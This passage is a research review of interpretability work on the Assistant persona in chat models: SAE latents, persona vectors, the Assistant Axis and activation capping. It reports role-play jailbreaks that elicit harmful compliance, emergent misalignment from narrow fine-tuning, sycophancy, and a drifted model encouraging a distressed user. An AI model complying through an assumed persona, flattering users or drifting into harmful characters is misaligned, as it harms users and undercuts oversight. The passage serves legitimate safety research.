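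Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for such latents in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They found 15 that make a speaker behave more like the Assistant. Most stay active during role-play, though usually more weakly, and are almost inactive when the model writes a story.

### Three settings

In the Assistant setting, the user writes an everyday message that expresses an emotion. The researchers rewrote each of 100 neutral messages in 75 ways, to express each of 25 emotions towards the model, about the user or about someone else. In the role-play setting, similar messages follow a system prompt that assigns one of four roles: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or a dog named Poppy. In the story setting, the user asks for a story in which a character expresses one of the emotions. The 42,500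 samples, each with a 50-token reply, include 7,500 from the Assistant setting, 30,000 from role-play and 5,000 from stories.

Danilov and colleagues applied SAEs with about 65,000 latents each to layers 9, 17 and 22. They recorded which latents were active on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, on "you" in the message and on "I" in the reply. There were 11,755 such latents at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22. Three filters removed most of them:

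- latents that fired too rarely (in under 40% of samples for the tokens between turns, or 60% for the pronouns)
- latents that fired about equally often for the Assistant, each of the four roles and the stories
- latents between turns that depended on the wording of the prompt, such as "You are" instead of "Respond as"

The researchers then steered with each remaining latent, adding or subtracting its direction at twice the latent's highest strength in the dataset. They used twelve prompts, four for each of three settings, and generated three replies per prompt in each direction, or 72 replies per latent. Another language model, Qwen 3.7 Max, compared these with 36 unsteered replies, described the effect and listed the replies that showed it. The researchers kept a latent only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 replies for at least two of the six combinations of setting and direction.

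After this step, 108 latents remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. Many change the tone of the text (childlike, formal) or bring in a subject such as heavy machinery. Such latents are rare at layer 9 but common at layers 17 and 22. Only 8 latents at layer 9, 5 at layer 17 and 2 at layer 22 bring out the Assistant.

### Latents that bring out the Assistant

Danilov and colleagues group the 15 latents by their effect on other speakers. Four replace the speaker with the Assistant, all at layer 9. Six give the speaker the Assistant's traits (one at layer 9, four at layer 17 and one at layer 22). Five give the speaker something of the Assistant's nature as an AI (three at layer 9, one at layer 17 and one at layer 22).

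When the model was playing Lyra, an elven archivist, steering with summoning latent 17452 made it stop speaking as Lyra and start analysing her, beginning with "the assumption that you are Lyra". Three of the four summoning latents also worked after the model had replied in character, so they do more than garble the instruction that assigns the role. But they worked only if the steering covered part of a later user message.

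Despite this effect, latent 17452 is never active when the Assistant speaks normally. It is active in every story sample and in no others. In a forum post on the study, *The Assistant in Disguise*, the researchers suggest that the summoning latents represent the model's current task, and that disrupting the task lets the default Assistant take over. If so, these latents help the model handle requests, and "summoning the Assistant" describes what happens when that process is disrupted.

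Trait latents do not change the speaker's identity. When latent 972 is strengthened, Lyra still introduces herself as Lyra but keeps asking whether the user has any questions. Latent 143 makes speakers comfort users and tell them that their feelings are valid.

The nature latents become more specific with depth. Latent 2575, at layer 9, makes speakers describe themselves as an AI or a language model. Latent 794, at layer 22, represents Gemma in particular, a language model developed by Google. Strengthening this "Gemma-LLM" latent turned Lyra into an assistant in a library that spans "three vast models". When it was weakened, the Assistant replied that it had no name in the way a person does, and suggested "Slightly".

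The table shows the percentage of samples in which some of these latents fire.

| Latent (layer) | Kind | Effect when strengthened | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Stories |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17452 (9) | summoning | discusses the role or story instead of writing it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 2575 (9) | nature | is an AI or language model | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
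| 143 (17) | trait | comforts and validates the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| 972 (17) | trait | asks whether there are questions | 85.1 | 89.9 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 2439 (17) | trait | says it is there to help | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| 794 (22) | nature | is Gemma, made by Google | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| 1417 (22) | trait | mentions having a task | 71.2 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 90.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

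### What stays active during role-play

On average, the trait latents fire in 81.8% of Assistant samples and 56.6% of role-play samples. Except for latent 2575, the trait and nature latents fire in at most 2.2% of story samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, whereas a story character lacks this core.

Latent 143 raises the role-play average a lot because it fires almost every time for all four roles. Without it, the trait latents fire in just under half of role-play samples, compared with 78% of Assistant samples. Latent 143 is also a special case because every user message in the dataset expresses an emotion, so there is always a feeling to validate, even when the model plays a factory robot.

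The percentages count any activity, however faint. Latent 794 fires in 11% of the janitor's samples, but its average strength there is only about 4% of its average for the Assistant. Latent 143 is a little over half as strong for the janitor as for the Assistant.

Some of the overlap may come from the roles themselves. Teachers ask whether there are any questions and robots have tasks, so latents for these traits would be active in a good portrayal even if the model retained nothing of the Assistant. Latent 2575 is better evidence that the model retains a core of the Assistant, because it fires in about three-quarters of the samples for the janitor and the teacher, who are supposed to be human. Its activity in these roles also complicates the firefighter test proposed for latent 2138, since a model playing a human may still represent the speaker as an AI.

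Some replies are consistent with this. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was playing an engineer and was asked whether it was a large language model. It answered that it was both an engineer and a large language model.

### Why story characters look different

The contrast with stories is the most striking result, but the second filter exaggerates it. For each latent, the filter computes a normalised entropy over six categories (the Assistant, the four roles and stories):

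$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the latent's firing rate in category $i$ divided by the sum of its rates in all six. The filter removes latents whose entropy $H$ is above 0.95. It therefore removes a latent that fires equally often in all six categories ($H = 1$), but keeps one that fires equally often for the Assistant and the four roles and never in stories ($H = \ln 5/\ln 6 \approx 0.90$).

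A latent that fires in every Assistant and role-play sample can therefore be kept only if it fires in fewer than about 17% of stories. Any latent that the Assistant shares equally with the roles and the story characters is removed before the comparison. The same problem also affects the study's finding that the Assistant and role-play settings share 30, 44 and 24 latents at the three layers, while the Assistant and story settings share only 1, 7 and 4.

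Steering gives some independent support. All six trait latents affected the roles, but only 1417 also changed the behaviour of story characters. Among the nature latents, the early ones did not affect story characters, but those at layers 17 and 22 did.

Role-play and story requests differ in more than the kind of speaker. In role-play, the user tells the character about a feeling. In a story request, the user expresses no feeling and the characters don't address the user, so there is nothing to activate a latent for comforting users. Danilov and colleagues accept that a story doesn't need to express the Assistant's traits. They also chose different characters for the two settings to avoid overlap from shared details. A story in which a distressed pupil talks to Jane the teacher would show whether latent 143 depends on role-play or just on someone needing comfort.

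The Assistant and story characters share many emotion representations. Sofroniew and colleagues obtained much the same emotion directions when they presented their dialogues between generically named speakers as a story told by the Assistant. This is compatible with Danilov and colleagues' result, because a model could represent fear the same way for everyone and still produce offers of help only for speakers who answer a user.

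### Immersive Simulation Mode

Danilov and colleagues expected to find a latent for the Assistant's way of speaking, separate from its traits and identity, but did not find one. Narrative latents make text more vivid and literary, and the Assistant's plain style seems to depend on certain ones being inactive. Weakening 11 of them made the model sound like the Assistant, even in role-play and stories.

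Two of the 11, latents 4360 and 133 at layer 9, are the clearest signs of what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside the character. Without this mode, the result reads like the Assistant trying to play the part. For example, when the unsteered model plays Lyra, she adjusts her spectacles and smooths her velvet robe before greeting the visitor. With latent 133 weakened, she says, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

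Latent 4360 seems to start the mode. It is active on only 1–3% of tokens, but it fires at least once in every requested story and in 91–100% of samples for each role, compared with 7.7% of Assistant samples. When the model continues a story opening without being asked for a story, the latent fires in 20.5% of samples.

Latent 133 stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. It fires in all stories, whether requested or continued, and in at least 97.5% of samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog. It fires in 45% of samples for the teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's, and in 4.3% for the Assistant itself.

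The researchers also tested the 11 narrative latents with much gentler steering, at a quarter to a half of a typical peak strength. They measured how far the model's activations moved along a line from the Assistant's average to the roles' average, and corrected for the movement expected from a random latent at the same angle to the line. Strengthening each latent moved the activations towards the roles, and weakening it moved them towards the Assistant. At the layer where each latent had its largest effect, the gap between strengthening and weakening it was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random latents' results. Random latents often produce effects as large as the weakest of these, but the agreement in direction across all 11 is less likely to be due to chance.

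The mode sometimes appears in the default Assistant. Latent 133 fired most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16.2%), and more often when the emotion concerned the user or the Assistant than someone else. Playful messages triggered it about 6% of the time. One user called Gemma a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle a dispute over a shared drive. The reply opened with a stage direction in which Gemma adjusts its "digital spectacles". With latent 133 weakened, Gemma simply offered to help.

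In the published example of stress, a user can't decide on a yoga mat, and Gemma suggests taking a deep breath "with me". With latent 133 weakened, the reply is almost the same, but without the suggestion that Gemma breathes. So the figure of 23% doesn't mean that this many stressed users got a theatrical reply.

### Llama's slower drift

Danilov and colleagues repeated the study on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different group. They found six trait latents and three nature latents. Together these fired in 74.2% of Assistant samples, 56.4% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories. Because the findings were similar, the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of Gemma or its SAEs. The doubts about stories remain, because both studies used the same prompts and entropy filter.

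A single Llama latent, 101460 at layer 15, does much of what latents 4360 and 133 do in Gemma. It fires in nearly every role-play and requested story sample, in 85.8% of continued stories and in no Assistant samples. It stayed inactive on the first turn even with the messages that made Gemma respond theatrically.

This changed in longer conversations. The researchers had Qwen 3.7 Max play the user for ten turns, starting from 12 emotional messages that had triggered the mode in Gemma or from 12 neutral ones. In the emotional conversations, latent 133 in Gemma was active from the first turn and averaged 72% of its usual level for roles. In Llama, latent 101460 started at zero and reached its usual level for roles by the fourth turn. Neither latent was very active in the neutral conversations. In an emotional conversation about tiling a kitchen, Llama began with sensible advice, but by the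 tenth turn it was describing how it held the user close and guided their hand to the putty knife.

This shows that a user can draw Llama into the mode, but not how often real users do. The simulated user had instructions to keep up the emotion, to keep treating the model as if it had a body if the opening message did, and, if anything, to deepen the immersion. The latent also doesn't determine what Llama writes. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals while the latent was active.

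Danilov and colleagues think the mode is likely a component of drift along the Assistant Axis. They also suggest that it amplifies Gemma's tendency to express distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found strong negative emotion in over 70% of eight-turn conversations with the largest Gemma 3 model, and in under 1% of those with models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The suggestion is plausible, but testing it would require steering with latent 133 in the Gemma conversations.

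### How reliable the labels are

The labels for all these latents depend on the judge model and on strong steering. In a sample of 191 replies, the judge found 98% of the effects that a human annotator saw, and the annotator agreed with 90% of the effects the judge reported. This shows that the judge identifies effects in the replies accurately, but not that an effect is specific to the latent.

To check specificity, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each layer. Of these 150 directions, 86 passed the same steering test as the real latents, so passing it means little by itself. But none of the 86 brought out the Assistant. If they had done so as often as the real latents at each layer, three or four would have brought it out. Most of that expected number comes from layer 9, so the control is weak evidence about the rarer latents at layers 17 and 22.

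A label based on steering at a single strength can also be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that is active when the model says it is an AI. They asked the model introspective questions, such as which question fascinates it. Without steering, 97.2% of the replies included such a disclaimer, and 5.6% used a collective "we". At a moderate negative strength, 61.1% included the disclaimer, and every reply used the collective "we". The text remained as varied as before, so the model hadn't broken down.

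Steering a similar latent in Qwen3 1.7B in either direction reduced the rate of disclaimers from 87.5% to almost nothing at the extremes, so the rate doesn't simply rise or fall with the latent's strength. Danilov and colleagues based their labels only on steering at twice the peak strength in each direction, and some of their latents may have a different effect at the strengths they reach on ordinary text.

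In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They think other latents, or the same information at other tokens, make up for the loss. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the trait latents can produce Assistant behaviour without any one of them being necessary for it.

### Other evidence on roles

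Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a prompt that told Claude 3.5 Haiku it was a preschool student. The model responded that it didn't know the square root of 27, though it gave the right answer without the role. It had latents for a child speaking and for the Assistant playing a child, and the role strengthened an "I don't know" response. This fits the idea that a role works partly by adjusting the Assistant's mechanisms, but the study is exploratory and covers only one prompt.

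*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a role can change how a model speaks while leaving much of what it represents as true unchanged. Models were given personas from eras that held beliefs now known to be false. They spoke fluently in character, but under pressure they often withdrew the false belief while staying in character. Classifiers trained on their activations also found little sign that the models had come to represent the beliefs as true.

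After more intensive character training, Llama 3.3 70B defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 14% for models that had only ordinary fine-tuning on the persona. So a retained core may be typical of roles assigned in a prompt, but not of every character a model can be trained to play.

### The missing base model

Danilov and colleagues examined only chat models, so they can't show that chat tuning introduced any of these latents. People comfort each other and offer help all over the internet, so a base model needs to represent both. Even the Gemma-LLM latent could have started as a latent for text about Google's language models. *The Assistant in Disguise* speculates that tuning assembles the Assistant mostly from representations formed in pre-training. Applying Latent Scaling to Gemma 3 4B and its base model would test whether chat tuning introduced each latent.

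Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for latents that activate when text is directed at someone, in both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Being directed at someone is also one difference between role-play and a story. To find one of these latents, they gave the model the same text with an instruction either to respond to the user or to continue the passage, and chose the latent whose activity differed most between the two instructions.

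The base and chat-tuned versions were about equally able to work out who was being addressed in a group conversation. In most cases, they got worse at this when the researchers changed the weights so that the network could no longer write along the latent's direction. This ability therefore seems to predate chat tuning.

Chat tuning changed the effect on sycophancy. Sun and colleagues took a latent from each base model and strengthened it in both the base and chat versions, using moral disputes in which human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. In Gemma, this raised the log-odds of telling users that they were not at fault by 1.74 in the chat version and by less than 0.001 in the base version. In Llama, the increases were 1.28 in the chat version and 0.10 in the base version. Tuning seems to have given an existing representation a new influence on the reply, much as it linked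 refusals to the existing representation of unfamiliar names.

To see whether that influence depends on the label "user", Sun and colleagues tuned two Gemma 2 base models using "John" instead. The resulting models were about as sycophantic towards five other names as towards John.

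## Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Researchers got the latents described so far from dictionaries, then worked out what each one responds to. For a persona vector, a researcher first names a trait, such as sycophancy, then computes the direction that separates replies with the trait from replies without it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which here means inventing facts instead of admitting ignorance. The Assistant Axis comes from a similar calculation for the Assistant's character as a whole.

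### From a description to a vector

The method begins with a plain-language description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes an evil model as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". The researcher turns the description into two opposing instructions, one calling for the trait and one suppressing it, and the model answers the same questions under each. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil reply recommends keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet.

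Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow Chen and colleagues in combining 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction. Another language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only replies that pass on both counts are used. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

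$$\mathbf{v}_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x\in D_t^+}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x\in D_t^-}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)$$

Here $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the replies with and without the trait, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)$ is the activation averaged over all the tokens of reply $x$. Both sets answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out, but the vector still includes anything else that regularly accompanies the trait. For example, if a model's evil replies also tend to be theatrical, the evil vector will contain some theatricality.

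### Tests on evil, sycophancy and hallucination

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that adding a persona vector to a model's activations brings out the corresponding trait. Later work supports this. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the evil vector produced dark, nihilistic replies and the hallucination vector produced invented Nobel Prize winners. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors in three Llama and Qwen chat models. Trait scores fell from between 4% and 34% to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination in Llama, where it dropped to 40% at the strongest setting.

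A vector can also be used to measure a trait, by projecting an activation onto it (calculating how far the activation extends in that direction). Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all shift activations along the same vectors, so a measurement taken before the reply could in principle predict the trait in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors can already be used this way, since their activity just before a reply predicts their activity within it well.

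Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the resulting personality shifts, and used the vectors to find training data that would induce a trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) improves on this screening by adding information about how each training example changes the weights. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a fixed set of trait directions at checkpoints so developers can notice a problem before training ends.

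The shift depends on the training method as well as the data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training Qwen2.5 on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, moved its activations about 8 units towards a misalignment direction. Secure code moved them less than half a unit. Training all the weights moved the activations away from the direction, by about the same amount for both kinds of code. A developer who calibrates a measure of this shift on one method therefore can't assume that it works for the other.

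Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds a trait's vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning to stop the model from learning that trait. Because the activations already contain the trait, training shifts the weights less toward it. The developer stops adding the vector after training.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Such training can make a model more willing to state things it doesn't know, because new facts and invented ones are both outside what it has learned. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Subtracting the hallucination vector afterwards brought hallucination down to its original level, but accuracy fell to 37%. Adding the vector during training also brought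 hallucination down to that level, but left accuracy at 79% and didn't reduce the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that displays a trait, which raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering. The table shows the trait score after training at the strongest setting. The last two columns show how often attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, succeeded after training without steering and after training with it.

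| Chat model | Trait | Trait score with steering (%) | Attacks succeeding without steering (%) | Attacks succeeding with steering (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| | hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| | hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| | hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

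Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at settings where the hallucination score was still above 96%. The vector may partly overlap with whatever controls refusal. Tang and colleagues raise another possibility, that the hallucination data had damaged refusal and the steering mostly prevented the damage. Each figure comes from a single training run.

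The weak suppression of hallucination doesn't contradict Chen and Arditi's result. They steered every layer while teaching true facts, whereas Tang and colleagues steered one layer while training on examples of the trait itself.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the logic of preventative steering with an experiment that reverses it. Steering a model away from a misalignment direction during full fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Steering with a random vector of the same length lowered misalignment.

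### How the axis is computed

*The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu, Jack Gallagher and colleagues, applies the same approach to whole characters in the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compiled 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, and had a language model write five system prompts for each. Each chat model answered 240 questions under every prompt, for a total of 1,200 replies per role. A judge model separated replies that were fully in character from those in which the model played the part but still identified itself as an AI. The researchers averaged the activations over each group of replies to get a role vector. They computed the average for the default Assistant from replies to the same questions with no system prompt or a neutral one.

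The axis is the Assistant's average minus the mean over the $R$ role vectors that were fully in character:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(r)}$$

Such a difference exists for any character, so computing it proves little. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role vectors vary most, is more informative. The first component has bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The default Assistant is 3% of the way in from one end of the range on this component, and at least 27% from either end on the next nine. The axis and the first component have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The three models also order the roles along the component in nearly the same way.

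This agreement is partly built into the data, because the analysis included role vectors from replies in which the model still called itself an AI. The vectors therefore differ in how much of the Assistant remains as well as in role. Repeating the analysis with only the fully in-character vectors would show whether the first component stays the same.

### Steering and drift along the axis

Lu and colleagues had the models play 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, while steering them away from the Assistant. Unsteered models usually accept such a role but still call themselves AI, and steering made them more likely to lose that identity. Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, while Llama took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, which resembles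 the theatrical writing of Immersive Simulation Mode.

Steering towards the Assistant makes models harder to misuse. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. These succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering reduced the jailbreaks' success rate substantially. The model usually still discussed the subject but redirected it, for instance from sabotaging a business to organising a boycott.

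A model can also move along the axis without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that preceded the lowest readings on the axis disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular authorial voice, pressed the model to reflect on its own processes, or demanded that it describe its experience.

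Most of the movement called "drift" seems to be a response to the latest message rather than something that builds up. The content of a user's message predicted the position of the next reply well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). In one conversation, a jailbreak got Qwen to play a broker of insider information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

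Models may drift more during coding than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long sessions where a model works as a coding agent. It measures drift in the text of the replies, such as when the model stops following a simple output format, so this drift may not match movement along the axis.

Distance from the Assistant moderately predicts harmful replies. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions, then followed each reply with a harmful question. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also matters. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

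To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping. With the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{a}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 5. An activation with a projection of 3 gets $2\mathbf{a}$ added, which raises its projection to 5, and one with a projection of 8 is unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift both activations. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the typical projection for the default Assistant and capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

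Capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be somewhat smaller. They also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user who spoke of leaving the world behind. With capping, it treated the user's messages as signs of serious distress.

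### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues fed role-play replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base model, which has no chat tuning. They computed the role vectors again and found nearly identical principal components, so the base model represents much the same differences between characters when it processes the text. But the chat model wrote that text, so this doesn't show that the base model would produce the same range of characters itself.

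Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more descriptions of someone friendly, kind or helpful, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful human characters from pre-training and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

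Kassem and colleagues showed with their baking latent that a base model can respond to a direction it rarely activates itself. The steering result therefore shows that the direction already has a related meaning in the base model, but not how much the base model uses it.

The evidence for single traits is more direct because Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed persona vectors from a base model's own writing. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. In OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pre-training, but they could already steer the finished chat model. The timing varied by trait, with evil near full strength early on and humour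 having barely emerged by the end.

### Directions and latents compared

A persona vector covers only a trait that someone thought to name, whereas a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody specified in advance. For example, latent 6583 in Gemma's crosscoder responds roughly to the model having no access to today's gold price, which few people would have listed as a character trait. However, a dictionary may have no single latent for the trait a researcher cares about.

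The latents are also usually measured at different places in a conversation from persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, which come from activations averaged over the reply. Latent 2138 responds to personal questions in the user's turn, and latent 62019, for false information, is often active on template tokens. A latent's activation could therefore help cause movement along a persona vector or the Assistant Axis. For example, demands that the model describe its experience push replies away from the Assistant, and they should also activate latent 2138. Nobody seems to have measured both effects in the same conversation.

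A latent is inactive on most tokens, so any activity is informative, whereas the activation on every token has some projection onto a direction, whether or not the trait is relevant. Researchers therefore need to know the normal range of projections onto the Assistant Axis to interpret any one of them, which is why capping needs a calibrated threshold.

Finally, a persona vector may combine many latents. If an SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of latents plus a constant, subtracting the two averages removes the constant and leaves

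$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_j\left(\bar f_j^{+}-\bar f_j^{-}\right)\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\bar f_j^{+}$ and $\bar f_j^{-}$ are latent $j$'s average strengths on replies with and without the trait, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the difference between the average reconstruction errors. Each latent's weight is the amount by which the trait raises its average strength.

Suppose three latents, for manipulation, insults and theatrical prose, have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Their average strengths are 6.5, 3 and 4 on evil replies and 0.5, 0 and 2 on harmless ones. With no reconstruction error, the evil vector is

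$$\mathbf{v} = 6\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{manipulation}} + 3\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{insults}} + 2\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{theatrical}}$$

The evil vector's length is $\sqrt{36+9+4} = 7$, so its cosine similarities with the three latents are 0.86, 0.43 and 0.29. A harmless ghost story in which only the theatrical latent is active, at strength 7, has a projection onto the evil vector of $7 \times 2/7 = 2$. A quietly manipulative reply in which only the manipulation latent is active, at strength 2, has a projection of $2 \times 6/7 \approx 1.7$. The ghost story therefore scores higher on the evil vector than the manipulative reply, while the separate latents would show the difference between them.

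Chen and colleagues compared persona vectors with SAE latents and, according to Marks and colleagues, found that the evil vector breaks down into latents for narrower concepts such as psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These latents are also active on pre-training text that illustrates the concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken did something similar with latents from their crosscoder for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They computed three persona vectors in Llama and searched for the latents with the most similar directions. The table lists some of the closest latents and their cosine similarities.

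| Persona vector | Related latents |
|---|---|
| Evil | torture and sadism (0.35); manipulation and exploitation (0.31); attempts to bypass safety measures (0.27); dramatic prose (0.27) |
| Hallucination | formal or technical style (0.26); corporate or legal language (0.26); satirical news (0.24); dramatic prose (0.20) |
| Sycophancy | first-person emotional language and narcissism (0.38); sarcasm and exaggeration (0.26); greetings and offers of help from an assistant (0.24) |

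These similarities are much higher than chance would produce. The best match among 131,072 random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions, like Llama's activations, would have a cosine of only about 0.07. But no latent comes close to matching a whole vector. A cosine of 0.38 means that the latent accounts for about 14% of the vector's squared length. The ten latents closest to the evil vector would together account for about 73% if they were at right angles, but several have related meanings and probably overlap, so the true share is likely lower. The dramatic prose latent appears for both the evil and hallucination vectors, which suggests that these vectors partly capture playing a role.

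Jiralerspong and Bricken then used the ten closest shared latents to translate each vector into Qwen's activations. They averaged the latents' Qwen directions, weighting each by its cosine similarity with the Llama vector. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter and agree much as Llama did. The translated evil vector made Qwen manipulative and predatory, whereas the original had made Llama nihilistic.

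A persona vector has therefore been approximated with crosscoder latents, but this doesn't show what chat tuning added, because both models were already chat-tuned and the translation used only latents they share. Kassem and colleagues also compared persona directions with crosscoder latents, for models with emergent misalignment, but they too started from chat models.

Nobody appears to have expressed the Assistant Axis in crosscoder latents, or any persona vector in the latents of a crosscoder for a base model and its chat version. The closest result for the axis is from Danilov and colleagues, who consider Immersive Simulation Mode a latent-level counterpart of drift along the axis. But they found the mode using SAE latents in chat models and didn't compare those models with base models. The link between chat-specific latents and these directions is therefore inferred. Researchers could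 test it by computing the axis for Gemma 2 2B and comparing how much of it the 134 chat-only latents account for with how much 134 shared latents do.

### How specific and reliable the directions are

Several results suggest that persona vectors are less precise than their names imply. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles. These vectors were not built for that purpose, but they worked about as well as a direction computed specifically for sycophancy. Steering a trait with a vector therefore doesn't show that the vector represents only that trait. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlap, probably because descriptions of anxious people often mention lapses of attention.

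Zeng and colleagues tested how widely the method works, using 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model scored lower and steering added at least 10 points. The rest were intractable. In Qwen, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

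A trait that already scores near the maximum has little room to rise, so failing to amplify it is weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for it. Subtracting the vector would be a better test.

The vectors' effects also don't simply add up. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 general traits. Some steerable traits weakened each other so much that both scores fell by more than 20 points. This never happened when either trait was a natural one. The researchers used the maximum strength for both vectors, so some of the interference could come from pushing the activations too far.

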